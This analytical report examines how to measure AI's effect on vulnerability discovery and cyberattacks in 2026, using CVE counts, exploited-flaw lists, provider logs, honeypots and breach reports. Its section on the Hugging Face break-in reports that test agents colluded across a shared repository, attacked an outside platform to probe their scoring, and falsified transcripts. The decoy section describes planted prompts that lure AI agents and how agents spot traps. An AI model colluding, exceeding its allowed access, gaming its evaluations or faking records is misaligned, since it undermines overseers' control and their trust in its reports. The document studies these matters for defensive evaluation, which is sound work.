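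The equities count can understate how many flaws agencies disclose because it leaves out those that an agency finds through security research and intends to disclose quickly. Suppose agencies use AI to find 2,000 flaws in a year, send 1,950 straight to vendors through the clearinghouse, and submit 50 for equities review, where the board discloses 40 and keeps 10 secret. The agencies would have disclosed 1,990 flaws, but the equities count would be 40, almost the same as the 39 in fiscal 2023.

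### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws from several industries. The announcement gave no totals and did not name the participating companies. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) notes that the announcement also did not specify how the program would choose software to test or how long findings would stay among the participants.

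A longer private period would delay CVE records. If participants shared flaws among themselves for six months before publishing them, the public count could fall at first even while more flaws were being found. An evaluator comparing 2026 with earlier years would need to know when the program began and how long participants usually waited to publish.

Gold Eagle could also hide evidence of overlap between finders. One of its functions is to remove duplicates, according to CISA guidance quoted in *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. If five people report the same flaw and the program forwards one report, the maintainer won't know that five people found it. To preserve that evidence, the program would have to record the duplicates before removing them.

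Even complete records from Gold Eagle would cover only some of the flaws that AI finds. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) quotes Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, who doubts that anyone will see the clearinghouse as the first place to report a flaw. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, warned that the Carnegie Mellon University team handling the reports has too few funded analysts. Reports could wait for weeks or months, so a rise in the program's output might be due more to added staff than to an increase in discoveries.

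Moussouris also warned that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers. A thief who copied it would gain a large stockpile without having to find any flaws. The resulting attacks would raise the recorded count, and an evaluator who didn't know about the theft could mistake the increase for uplift from AI.

### Totals worth publishing

Moussouris urged the government to "establish a baseline now" so people could later judge whether Gold Eagle had helped. For an evaluator, the most useful start would be yearly counts of the flaws agencies reviewed, disclosed, kept and excluded. The classified report to Congress must already contain most of these counts. Publishing them would replace the assumed disclosure rates of 50% and 91% with an actual rate and show whether excluded flaws outnumber reviewed ones.

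The government could also publish how long it held flaws before disclosing them. The process's secretariat already has to record the date of each decision. Publishing separate figures for serious flaws would address Bekrar's objection that agencies could improve their disclosure rate by reporting trivial ones.

Gold Eagle could report how many distinct flaws it received, how many of them AI had found, how many people reported each one, and how long patches took. These figures concern flaws that are due to be fixed, so publishing totals after a delay would reveal little about intelligence operations.

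The most valuable number would come from comparing incoming reports with the flaws that the government keeps secret. Suppose it holds 80 flaws at the start of a year. During the year, honest finders report 16 of them, and intelligence agencies discover that foreign attackers have another 4 of them. The public rediscovery rate would be 20%, and the total known rediscovery rate would be 25%. Only a government can make this comparison, because it requires access to a secret stockpile and some knowledge of what rivals hold.

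A rise in that rate from one year to the next would show that others were increasingly finding the same flaws as the government. The rate would still leave out discoveries by rivals the agencies had not noticed. Publishing only the combined percentage, averaged over three years, would hide the size of the stockpile and make it hard to link a change to a particular operation.

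## Counting vulnerabilities exploited in attacks

When investigators detect an attack and identify the vulnerability it used, that vulnerability can go onto a public list of exploited flaws. Each entry represents at least one real attack, so these lists are a more direct indicator of attacks than exploit prices or disclosure totals. But the lists omit attacks that nobody notices, and the counts are often so small that random variation can hide a moderate rise.

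### How a vulnerability gets onto a list

Somebody has to notice an intrusion, identify the flaw behind it and report it, and whoever keeps the list has to accept the evidence.

Google publishes a yearly count of exploited zero-days. The latest edition, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), combines Google's investigations with outside reports that Google considers reliable. CISA's catalog also includes flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch existed, and Mosk notes that it focuses on US government networks. The security company VulnCheck keeps a similar but larger catalog and dates each flaw by the first public report of exploitation.

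VulnCheck's count depends on many contributors. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, first reported by 79 sources. Patchstack, which issues CVE identifiers for WordPress plugins, was the first to report 70 of them. The total was only about 45 higher than in the previous half-year, so a change in one contributor's effort could create or erase the growth.

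The lists count flaws, not attacks. A flaw used against one journalist and a flaw used against thousands of companies each add one entry, while an attack that needs three flaws adds three. Google's count of exploited flaws in phones rose from 9 in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute this partly to attacks that combined three or more flaws and partly to researchers recovering more of the flaws used in each attack.

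Sources also define zero-days differently. VulnCheck and Mosk check whether attackers exploited the flaw before its CVE record was published, while Google checks whether they exploited it before the patch was released. Suppose a vendor releases a patch on Monday, attackers study it and exploit the flaw on Wednesday, and the CVE record appears on Friday. The flaw counts as a zero-day by the CVE date but not by Google's definition.

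### Google's yearly counts

Google's current figures are 100 exploited zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The numbers for most years have changed since Google first gave them:

| Year | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 69 | 106 |
| 2022 | 41 | 63 |
| 2023 | 97 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | 90 | 90 |

The earlier figures for 2021 and 2022 come from Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). The large revisions probably reflect a change in who was counting, because two Google teams reported jointly for the first time in the edition introduced by Stone and Sadowski's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (2024). Comparing the old figure of 41 for 2022 with the new figure of 97 for 2023 gives a rise of 137%. The rise is 54% using the later 2022 figure of 63, given in SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* (2025).

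Google may have missed many attacks even though it revised its totals for 2023 and 2024 by only 3% and 4%, because it assigns each zero-day to the year of its disclosure. If attackers used a flaw secretly in 2025 and investigators discover it in 2027, it will count towards 2027. An earlier year's total changes only when somebody learns that attackers were already using a flaw disclosed in that year.

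Google also warns that some counts may have fallen because attackers hide better. Browser flaws made up less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, a historical low. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser makers' defenses are working, but also judge that attackers have become harder to observe. They think the count of 14 zero-days in edge devices is too low, because most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on ordinary computers. Google attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, which could mean that the groups used fewer or that investigators detected fewer.

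### Searching old records for missed attacks

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) provides better evidence of what such lists miss. Since February 2008, the security company Symantec had recorded the programs that consenting customers downloaded, including programs that no one suspected at the time. The record covered about 300 million distinct files on 11 million computers.

Bilge and Dumitras began with disclosed flaws in Windows and Windows software. They looked up the malware that Symantec had since linked to each flaw and searched the old record for the malicious files' digital fingerprints. If one of the files had reached a customer's computer before the flaw was disclosed, attackers had been exploiting a zero-day.

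The search found 18 exploited zero-days disclosed between 2008 and 2011. Only seven were publicly known to have been zero-days, a detection share of 39%. With so few cases, the 95% range from chance alone is roughly 20% to 60%. Symantec's analysts had listed 43 zero-days over the same four years according to the paper's yearly figures, but the paper elsewhere gives the total as 31. Dividing these totals by 39% suggests the true number was between 80 and 110, in line with the paper's suggestion that there were perhaps more than twice as many as people had thought.

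This estimate could be too high or too low. The search worked best for malware that reached many ordinary computers, while analysts tended to hear about attacks on prominent organizations. This difference reduces the overlap and pushes the estimated total up. The total also leaves out attacks on flaws that were still secret in 2012, because neither the search nor the analysts could identify them.

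The attacks lasted between 19 days and 30 months before disclosure. The median was eight months, and the average, which later researchers have often used, was 312 days. Dumitraș, in *Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks*, describes these durations as lower bounds. Two of the 18 attacks appear in the first month of Symantec's record, so they may have started earlier.

Most of the attacks before disclosure were also small, with 15 of the 18 flaws affecting fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. For the flaws whose attacks could be followed over time, attack volume rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000 after disclosure. Sensors are therefore much more likely to register the mass attacks that follow disclosure than the few careful ones before it.

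The method missed at least 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts knew about. It could not detect attacks through websites, and it had trouble detecting malicious documents and malware that changes its form from one copy to the next. An evaluator could run a similar search for 2026 if security companies keep this year's records, but would have to wait for the flaws to become public. If AI makes it easy to write different malware for every victim, searching for identical files will find less than it did in 2012.

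### Exploited flaws in the first half of 2026

Google has not yet published a count for 2026, but several companies have published counts for the first half of the year:

| List | Exploited flaws | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | 495 | Up 15% |
| Flashpoint | 239 | Not given |
| Recorded Future | 215 | Up 34% |
| CISA | 82 | Not given |

The baseline for VulnCheck's rise is 432 in the first half of 2025, from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation*. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives the figures for Flashpoint and CISA, and ThreatCluster's *Surge in Exploited CVEs and Malware Activity in H1 2026* (2026) gives those for Recorded Future. The largest list has six times as many entries as the smallest, so an evaluator should follow a single list over time.

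Even a single list can grow for administrative reasons. Software for managing websites made up a third of VulnCheck's entries, more than in earlier periods, and many of these entries were WordPress plugins. Garrity links a large increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to Patchstack and two other companies, which began issuing many CVE identifiers for plugins. Before a plugin flaw had an identifier, attacks on it could not have appeared on the list.

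### Flaws credited to AI

Garrity also asked whether attackers favor flaws found with AI. He combined his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic with a list from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws, or 1.3%. The rate for all flaws was 1.4%, which he calculated by dividing the 495 newly exploited flaws by the number of CVE records published in the half-year. He concluded that AI-discovered flaws are not inherently more likely to be exploited, and that the danger from AI discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

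The two rates are not quite comparable because the 495 include 148 flaws that had been public for more than a year, whereas most of the AI-credited flaws were recent. Without those 148, the general rate falls to about 1%. The AI-credited rate is based on only 14 exploited flaws, and its 95% range is 0.7% to 2.2%, so it could be somewhat lower than the general rate or twice as high.

Attackers had also had little time. Project Glasswing began in April, and Microsoft and OpenAI announced similar programs in May, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026). Garrity's skepticism rested partly on Anthropic's public list of its findings, which had stalled. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counted 1,596 flaws reported to maintainers. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087, so the work had continued despite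 the pause in the list.

A larger problem is that people working on defense found and reported almost all of the 1,061 flaws. Most will have been patched, and their finders had a reason to mention AI. If investigators catch an attacker using a flaw found with AI, the record may credit the investigators or nobody, and the flaw is listed as an ordinary zero-day.

If attackers had used AI to find half of the flaws that VulnCheck listed as exploited by the day of publication, none of those flaws would carry an AI credit, and the AI-credited rate would still be 14 in 1,061. If attackers would not have found those flaws without AI, the extra flaws would raise the general rate and make AI-credited flaws look safer by comparison. In May 2026, Google announced that it had caught one such attacker with an AI-developed zero-day exploit, the first it knew of, according to Backlist's *Google reports first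 AI-developed zero-day exploit seen in the wild* (2026).

### Project Glasswing as a natural experiment

Mosk compares firms with and without access to Claude Mythos Preview. The treated group is the twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, plus IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda, none of which could join later.

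Mosk uses a method called difference-in-differences. It measures how much the treated firms changed after gaining access and subtracts the change at the comparison firms over the same period. His main equation, applied to each firm and month from October 2025 to September 2026, is

log(1 + disclosures) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft having more software than Tenda. The month effect accounts for anything that changed disclosures at every firm by the same proportion. Access is 1 for a treated firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the remaining change in disclosures associated with having the model. The method assumes that without Glasswing both groups' disclosures would have grown at the same proportional rate.

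Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, access more than doubled disclosures, adding about 36 a month to each firm's earlier average of 29. A test designed for small numbers of treated firms gives a p-value of 0.002, meaning chance would rarely produce a difference this large. When Mosk pretended the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect.

Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the new flaws were not trivial. Flaws credited to the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests the flaws were newly found rather than from a backlog. Vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had worked only on the treated firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a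 half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' software.

Other comparisons give smaller effects. Disclosures rose by about 40% relative to 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle and Intel, but this comparison has to end in May because some of those firms may have received access after that. Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's public models. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect from Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the estimated effect of Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%.

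To measure attacks, Mosk combined CISA's catalog with VulnCheck's. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the treated firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterward, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, a drop of about two thirds. The share that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure fell by about 70%. Compared with the 26 large firms, the share exploited within three months also fell by about two thirds. But the number of exploited flaws did not change significantly. The treated firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

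### Why the exploited share fell

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit can fall because attacks decline or because firms disclose more flaws. The 13 treated firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month before access and about 1,500 afterwards. If attackers were already exploiting four of each month's flaws in both periods, the share would drop from 1.1% to 0.3% even though attackers had changed nothing.

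This is almost inevitable because vendors often learn of a zero-day when somebody catches an attack, whereas a model scanning code usually finds flaws that nobody is known to be exploiting. More scanning therefore adds many flaws to the total but few exploited ones. This helps explain why VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited flaws to new CVE records fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026.

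Mosk acknowledges that if defenders were finding flaws before attackers could use them, the number of zero-days should fall, and that so far it has not. He expects any fall to come later, because the zero-days used between April and September were largely developed before the launch. He calls the decline in the share suggestive rather than established, since only 13 firms had access. He also notes that his dates show when an attack became publicly known, not when it began, and that the treated firms' own security teams detect some of the attacks.

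The Chinese comparison is especially weak for attacks. Among exploited flaws disclosed before the launch, the first evidence of attacks appeared a median of 175 days after publication for Chinese products, but on the day of publication for the treated firms. In the main window, eight flaws in Chinese products had recorded attacks within three months, compared with 59 at the treated firms. Investigators seem to notice attacks on Chinese products later, so a low early count for those products is weak evidence of how many attacks occurred.

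The design also can't measure uplift to attackers in general. If criminals using open-weight models attacked every firm's software twice as often, the month effect would absorb the increase. Mosk's comparison would detect only a change that affected the treated firms differently from the others.

### How large a change would have to be

The treated firms have about four exploited zero-days a month, or 24 in six months. Even if attackers behaved identically in the next six months, chance would make the count somewhat higher or lower. A common rule for comparing two such counts, a and b, is that the difference stands out from chance when it is larger than

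1.96 × √(a + b)

If the first count is 24, a second count of 40 just passes, because the difference is 16 and the formula gives 15.7. A count of 39 does not. In the other direction, 12 passes and 13 does not. Only a rise of about two thirds or a fall of about half would therefore stand out. Larger counts allow smaller changes to show:

| Comparison | Earlier count | Smallest rise that stands out | Smallest fall that stands out |
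|---|---|---|---|
| Treated firms' zero-days, six months each | 24 | 67% | 50% |
| Treated firms' zero-days, one year each | 48 | 46% | 38% |
| Google's zero-days, one year each | 90 | 32% | 28% |
| VulnCheck's list, six months each | 452 | 13% | 13% |

A real increase can also fail this test by chance. If attackers' true rate rose by two thirds, the expected count would be 40, but the observed count would be lower than that about half the time. The true rate would have to almost double to give an 80% chance of detecting the change.

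Mosk's test of the number of exploited flaws had even less data. It uses the 26 large firms and stops in May, so it covers only two months after the launch, in which the treated firms would normally have about eight zero-days. Even if the earlier rate were known precisely, the count would have had to rise to 15 or fall to 2 to stand out. This fits Mosk's conclusion that his counts rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The test could therefore easily have missed a 50% rise, even though it found the number unchanged.

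By the same rule, the fall in Google's count from 100 to 78 and the rise from 78 to 90 could both be due to chance. So could VulnCheck's 10% rise between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but its 15% rise over a full year is just large enough to stand out from chance. The true margins of error are wider than the formula gives, because investigators often find several flaws at once when they uncover a large campaign.

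Concealment can hide a rise in zero-day use no matter how much data the evaluator collects. Suppose the lists capture 40% of the zero-days used against the treated firms, recording 24 of 60. If the real number rises to 90, the lists record 36. That increase does not stand out, but two years of data would probably reveal it. If the detection share also fell to 27%, however, the lists would again record about 24, however long the evaluator waited. When the lists do show a rise, it could also have come from holders hurrying to use old exploits.

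### Time from disclosure to attack

Garrity reports that the median time from publication of a CVE record to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This sounds as if attackers had become a third faster, perhaps with AI. The full report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), gives the counts behind the median:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
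|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The share exploited within a month of publication was 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The median fell mainly because flaws more than a year old made up less of the list. That can happen without any attacker becoming faster. Suppose attackers start exploiting 100 recent flaws and 100 old ones each half-year. If disclosures rise by 45%, as VulnCheck found, and attackers exploit the same fraction of recent flaws at the same speed, the list will contain 145 recent flaws and 100 old ones, so the median age will fall.

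One row of the table suggests a change. In half a year, attackers began exploiting 75 flaws between 1 and 31 days after publication, up from an average of 40 per half-year in 2025. That increase is too large to be chance. But if the count had grown only in proportion to the number of CVE records, it would have been about 58, and the difference between 58 and 75 could be chance. Vendors may also have published some records sooner, which would have moved those flaws into this row from the one above.

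The fall in the top row is weak evidence that attackers are using fewer zero-days. The share exploited by the time of publication was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so the early 2026 figure is a return to that level after a high year. The number fell only from an average of 128 per half-year to 116, a drop that chance could easily explain.

For hidden attacks, these dates can be wrong by years. Public databases gave exploit release dates for four of the 18 zero-days that Bilge and Dumitras found, all within a day of disclosure. Symantec's old records showed that working exploits for those four flaws had already been in use for at least eight months. Mosk did not estimate the time from disclosure to attack, because attackers first exploited only five of the treated firms' launch-window flaws in the 90 days after disclosure.

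### Total CVE counts

Total counts of disclosed flaws, by contrast, are so large that chance can't plausibly explain their recent increases. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) describes Epoch AI's finding that 21 organizations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record. CyberScoop reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 206 flaws in June and then 622 in July.

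But these numbers measure what defenders publish rather than what attackers do, and the growth rate differs between trackers. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck reports 45% more CVE records than in the previous six months, while Flashpoint, which collects disclosures from its own sources, reports an 8% increase. An evaluator who divides the number of exploited flaws by either total will get a falling share, and should report the number itself as well.

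## Finding AI use in logs, forensics, decoys and breach reports

Lists of exploited flaws rarely show whether an attacker used AI. Other evidence sometimes does: AI providers' logs, the traces an attack leaves behind, decoy systems that invite attack, and the reports victims make to the authorities. Each source misses different attackers:

| Source | What it records | Who controls it | Whom it mostly misses |
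|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Requests to a hosted model and its replies | The AI company | Attackers who run a model themselves |
| Forensics | Code, files and system logs from an attack | The victim and any security firm it hires | Attackers who clean up or whom nobody notices |
| Decoys | Everything a visitor does on a fake system | Whoever runs the decoy | Attackers who pick their targets or check for decoys |
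| Breach reports | What victims tell an authority | The authority | Attackers whose victims notice nothing or stay silent |

### Provider logs

An attacker who uses a model hosted on a provider's servers sends the provider every request. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious cyber activity. They chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to match it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques, so the sample probably underrepresents accounts that did or revealed little.

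Most of these attackers used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% developed attack tools with it, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). The logs don't record how many attackers moved laterally without Claude.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

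Detection would have to have improved a lot to explain the whole increase. Suppose Anthropic caught 100 low-risk accounts and 50 riskier ones in the first half. If it caught 100 low-risk accounts again in the second half, it would have to catch about 127 riskier ones for them to make up 56% of the total. If the population of attackers hadn't changed, its chance of catching a riskier account would have to be about 2.5 times as high. The requests also changed in a way that suggests a real shift. Attackers asked for less help building tools and more help with tasks that imply they were already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts.

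The score rates how concerning a case is, but it does not measure uplift because it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. The number of techniques an attacker uses does not measure uplift either. The highest-scoring attacker, a spy group that Anthropic exposed in November 2025, used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out many stages of an attack without human direction.

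The number of banned accounts also doesn't reliably indicate the number of attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group linked to China that used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. One such group can look like dozens of users, while each company sees only part of the group's activity.

Attackers who run open-weight models on their own hardware don't appear in these logs, but their models trail closed ones in cyber capability by six to seven months. The study of the 832 banned accounts ended in March, so the best open-weight models of December were probably more capable than any model those accounts could use.

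### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The records of this attack were unusually complete. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, drew on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning, for its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

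OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. An investigator with only the victim's logs would have had little basis for that conclusion.

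Even with these records, the investigation was difficult. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI supplied a fuller set of transcripts only after the team pointed out gaps, and a small fraction of the activity was still missing. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

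Some of the records were also false. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. An evaluator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records the agent can't alter, such as network traffic stored by a separate machine.

### Traces in code

Google judged in May 2026, without such records, that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. Its evidence was the exploit itself, a script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool. The script contained tutorial-style explanations, a made-up severity score and detailed help menus, all in a textbook layout typical of language models.

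Google Threat Intelligence Group also considered the type of flaw, which came from the tool developer's mistaken assumption about when to trust a user. Language models are good at noticing this kind of reasoning error, while conventional testing tools mostly look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped with both the discovery and the exploit, but did not believe the model was its own Gemini.

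The evidence that AI helped write the script is stronger than the evidence that it helped find the flaw, which a person could have found without it. The case establishes AI use but doesn't measure uplift, because it doesn't show how long the criminals would have needed without AI. They had planned a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the exploit and alerting the vendor.

Attackers can remove such traces by deleting the comments, asking the model for a plainer style, or distributing a compiled program, which normally contains no comments. They can also add false traces. For example, a government team could have a model rewrite a handmade exploit to look like the work of amateurs. But most attackers have more reason to hide AI use than to fake it, so a count of exploits with visible traces is probably too low. As more programmers use AI for ordinary work, its style in malicious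 code will also be weaker evidence that the attacker needed it.

Attackers' mistakes can provide better evidence. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacker's model as DeepSeek from session logs the attacker had accidentally exposed. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on these sources of evidence, gives two similar cases. In one, a security company got into an attacker's private servers and found the instructions for Claude Code. In the other, researchers watched the infrastructure an attacker was using to develop malware. Such cases reveal a lot about individual operations but overrepresent careless attackers.

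### Decoys that identify AI agents

A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate users, so almost everyone who interacts with it is scanning or attacking. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* uses a decoy server to look for AI agents. The server contains hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a conventional program would ignore. The project then checks whether the timing of the replies is consistent with a language model. Its dashboard lists 16.6 million interactions, 14 potential AI agents and 3 confirmed ones.

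That is less than one potential agent per million interactions, but it isn't a share of attackers, because a single attacker can produce thousands of interactions. The method also misses agents that ignore planted instructions. When Pasquini and colleagues planted a request for the model's name, no agent gave the real one in 30 runs. In the 21 runs they examined for suspicion, every agent recognized the trick, and 12 called the system a decoy or trap because of it.

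Pasquini and colleagues designed decoys that instead request information as a normal part of using a service. In one, an agent seeking passwords for a fictional electricity substation must first state which model it runs on and write entries for a work log. If the agent gives no believable name, a program compares its writing with samples from known models. Another decoy identifies the harness, the software that lets a model run commands, partly from how long it waits before abandoning a slow request.

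| Test | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Model, from its stated name or its writing | 90–92% |
| Model, from its writing alone | 36–54% |
| Harness | 92% |
| Model told to lie, if the decoy believes any valid name | 8% |
| Model told to lie, if the decoy believes only names of models it has samples from | 79% |

The first two rows cover 15 models, so guessing would succeed about 7% of the time. The result for lying agents covers only six models attacking one decoy, and those six were unusually easy to identify from their writing alone. Across all 15 models, identification from writing alone was only 54% accurate on the same decoy. An attacker could also have an agent claim to be another model for which the decoy has samples, but the experiment did not test this.

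These decoys can fill part of the gap in provider logs because they also detect open-weight models. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attack attempts, including one by DeepSeek V4.1, a model not included in the laboratory tests. Pasquini and colleagues describe such findings as sparse, so the data can't yet support an estimate of how common these attacks are.

In the laboratory tests, the researchers already knew that the attacker was an AI agent when they tried to identify which model it was. On the internet, most visitors to a decoy are simple scanning programs. If 100 of 100,000 visitors are AI agents, a test that recognizes 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others would also flag 999 ordinary visitors. Only about 8% of the flagged visitors would be AI agents. An evaluator needs to know how often a test wrongly flags ordinary visitors before treating a count of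 flagged visitors as a count of agents.

Careful attackers have reasons to avoid decoys. A spy agency that wants files from one ministry gains nothing by attacking an unknown server, and using a zero-day against a decoy would reveal it to defenders. AI can also help attackers detect decoys. In one study that Pasquini and colleagues cite, an AI tool recognized open-source honeypots 97% of the time with a list of clues and 19% of the time without one. More convincing decoys may make detection harder. *Honeyval* (2026) found that decoys that used language models to write their replies largely fooled hacking agents.

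Decoys on the open internet are therefore best for tracking attackers who search widely for easy targets. To observe more selective attackers, a company can put a fake server or password file inside its real network, where an intruder who has already chosen that company may find it.

### Breach reports in autumn 2026

On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organizations in several sectors had reported attackers using AI hacking frameworks that security teams had built for testing. The attackers combined these with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. The NCSC singled out a framework called Artex, which attackers had reportedly used against the European Commission.

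The NCSC also stressed that the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, using tools that gave a typical attacker no new capability. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes the attacks as fast and low-cost. These descriptions fit throughput uplift, in which attackers do more of what they could already do. They provide little evidence about secret zero-days, which the typical attacker in these cases didn't need.

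Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives more precise figures for Japan. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, roughly eight times the spring rate or more. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning is evidence that the campaigns exist, but it can't show how much attacks have increased without a count from before October.

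All three sources place the change in September or October, which makes a real increase more likely. But British and American agencies share intelligence, so their warnings are not independent. Publicity about AI attacks may also have led victims in all three countries to look harder for intrusions.

### More attacks, more reports or more AI

The number of breach reports depends on how many attacks occur, what share of them victims report, and how many reports each attack produces. In Japan, an eightfold rise in reports could mean eight times as many attacks, or it could mean that attacks, the share reported, and the reports per attack each doubled. A single break-in at a supplier can produce many reports if each of its customers reports a breach. An evaluator could separate these causes by grouping reports that describe the same intrusion and by comparing the total with data from a fixed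 set of network sensors.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. If that share rose to 30%, recorded cybercrime would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

The choice of measure also affects the apparent trend, since counting only calls for support can miss a change in severity. According to Out-Law News' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks*, the NCSC reported in 2025 that nationally significant attacks had doubled in a year, while the number of calls for its support had not changed.

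Even a real rise in attacks that use AI can overstate uplift, because attackers might have carried out some of them without AI. Suppose there were 100 attacks in the spring, none of them with AI, and 200 in the autumn, 150 of them with AI. If attackers would have carried out 60 of those 150 by other means, AI added only the other 90, and there would have been 110 attacks in the autumn without it.

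Two British statements show why this distinction matters. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both can be true if attackers had mainly switched from manual methods to AI, or if they were exploiting old flaws rather than the newly discovered ones. It is also possible that many victims reported autumn attacks only in November.

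An evaluator could use the spread of public attack frameworks to test whether AI caused the increase. Because these attacks exploit known weaknesses, the evaluator could compare organizations that had those weaknesses with similar ones that had already fixed them, before and after a framework became popular. A rise concentrated in the first group would suggest that the framework was responsible. The evaluator would still have to account for attackers who already used other tools against the same organizations.

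The autumn figures also provide little information about governments, because a state team with its own tools would not show the signs of Artex or another public framework. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed that states were linked to about 75% of them.

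### Mandatory reporting in the EU

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could provide steadier evidence about exploited vulnerabilities. From September 11, 2026, it requires makers of software and connected devices to report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These reports go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

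No totals from the first three months appear to be public. The law requires ENISA to report on trends only every two years, so the first report may not arrive until 2028. The final notification must include any available information about the attacker, but companies don't have to state whether the attacker used AI.

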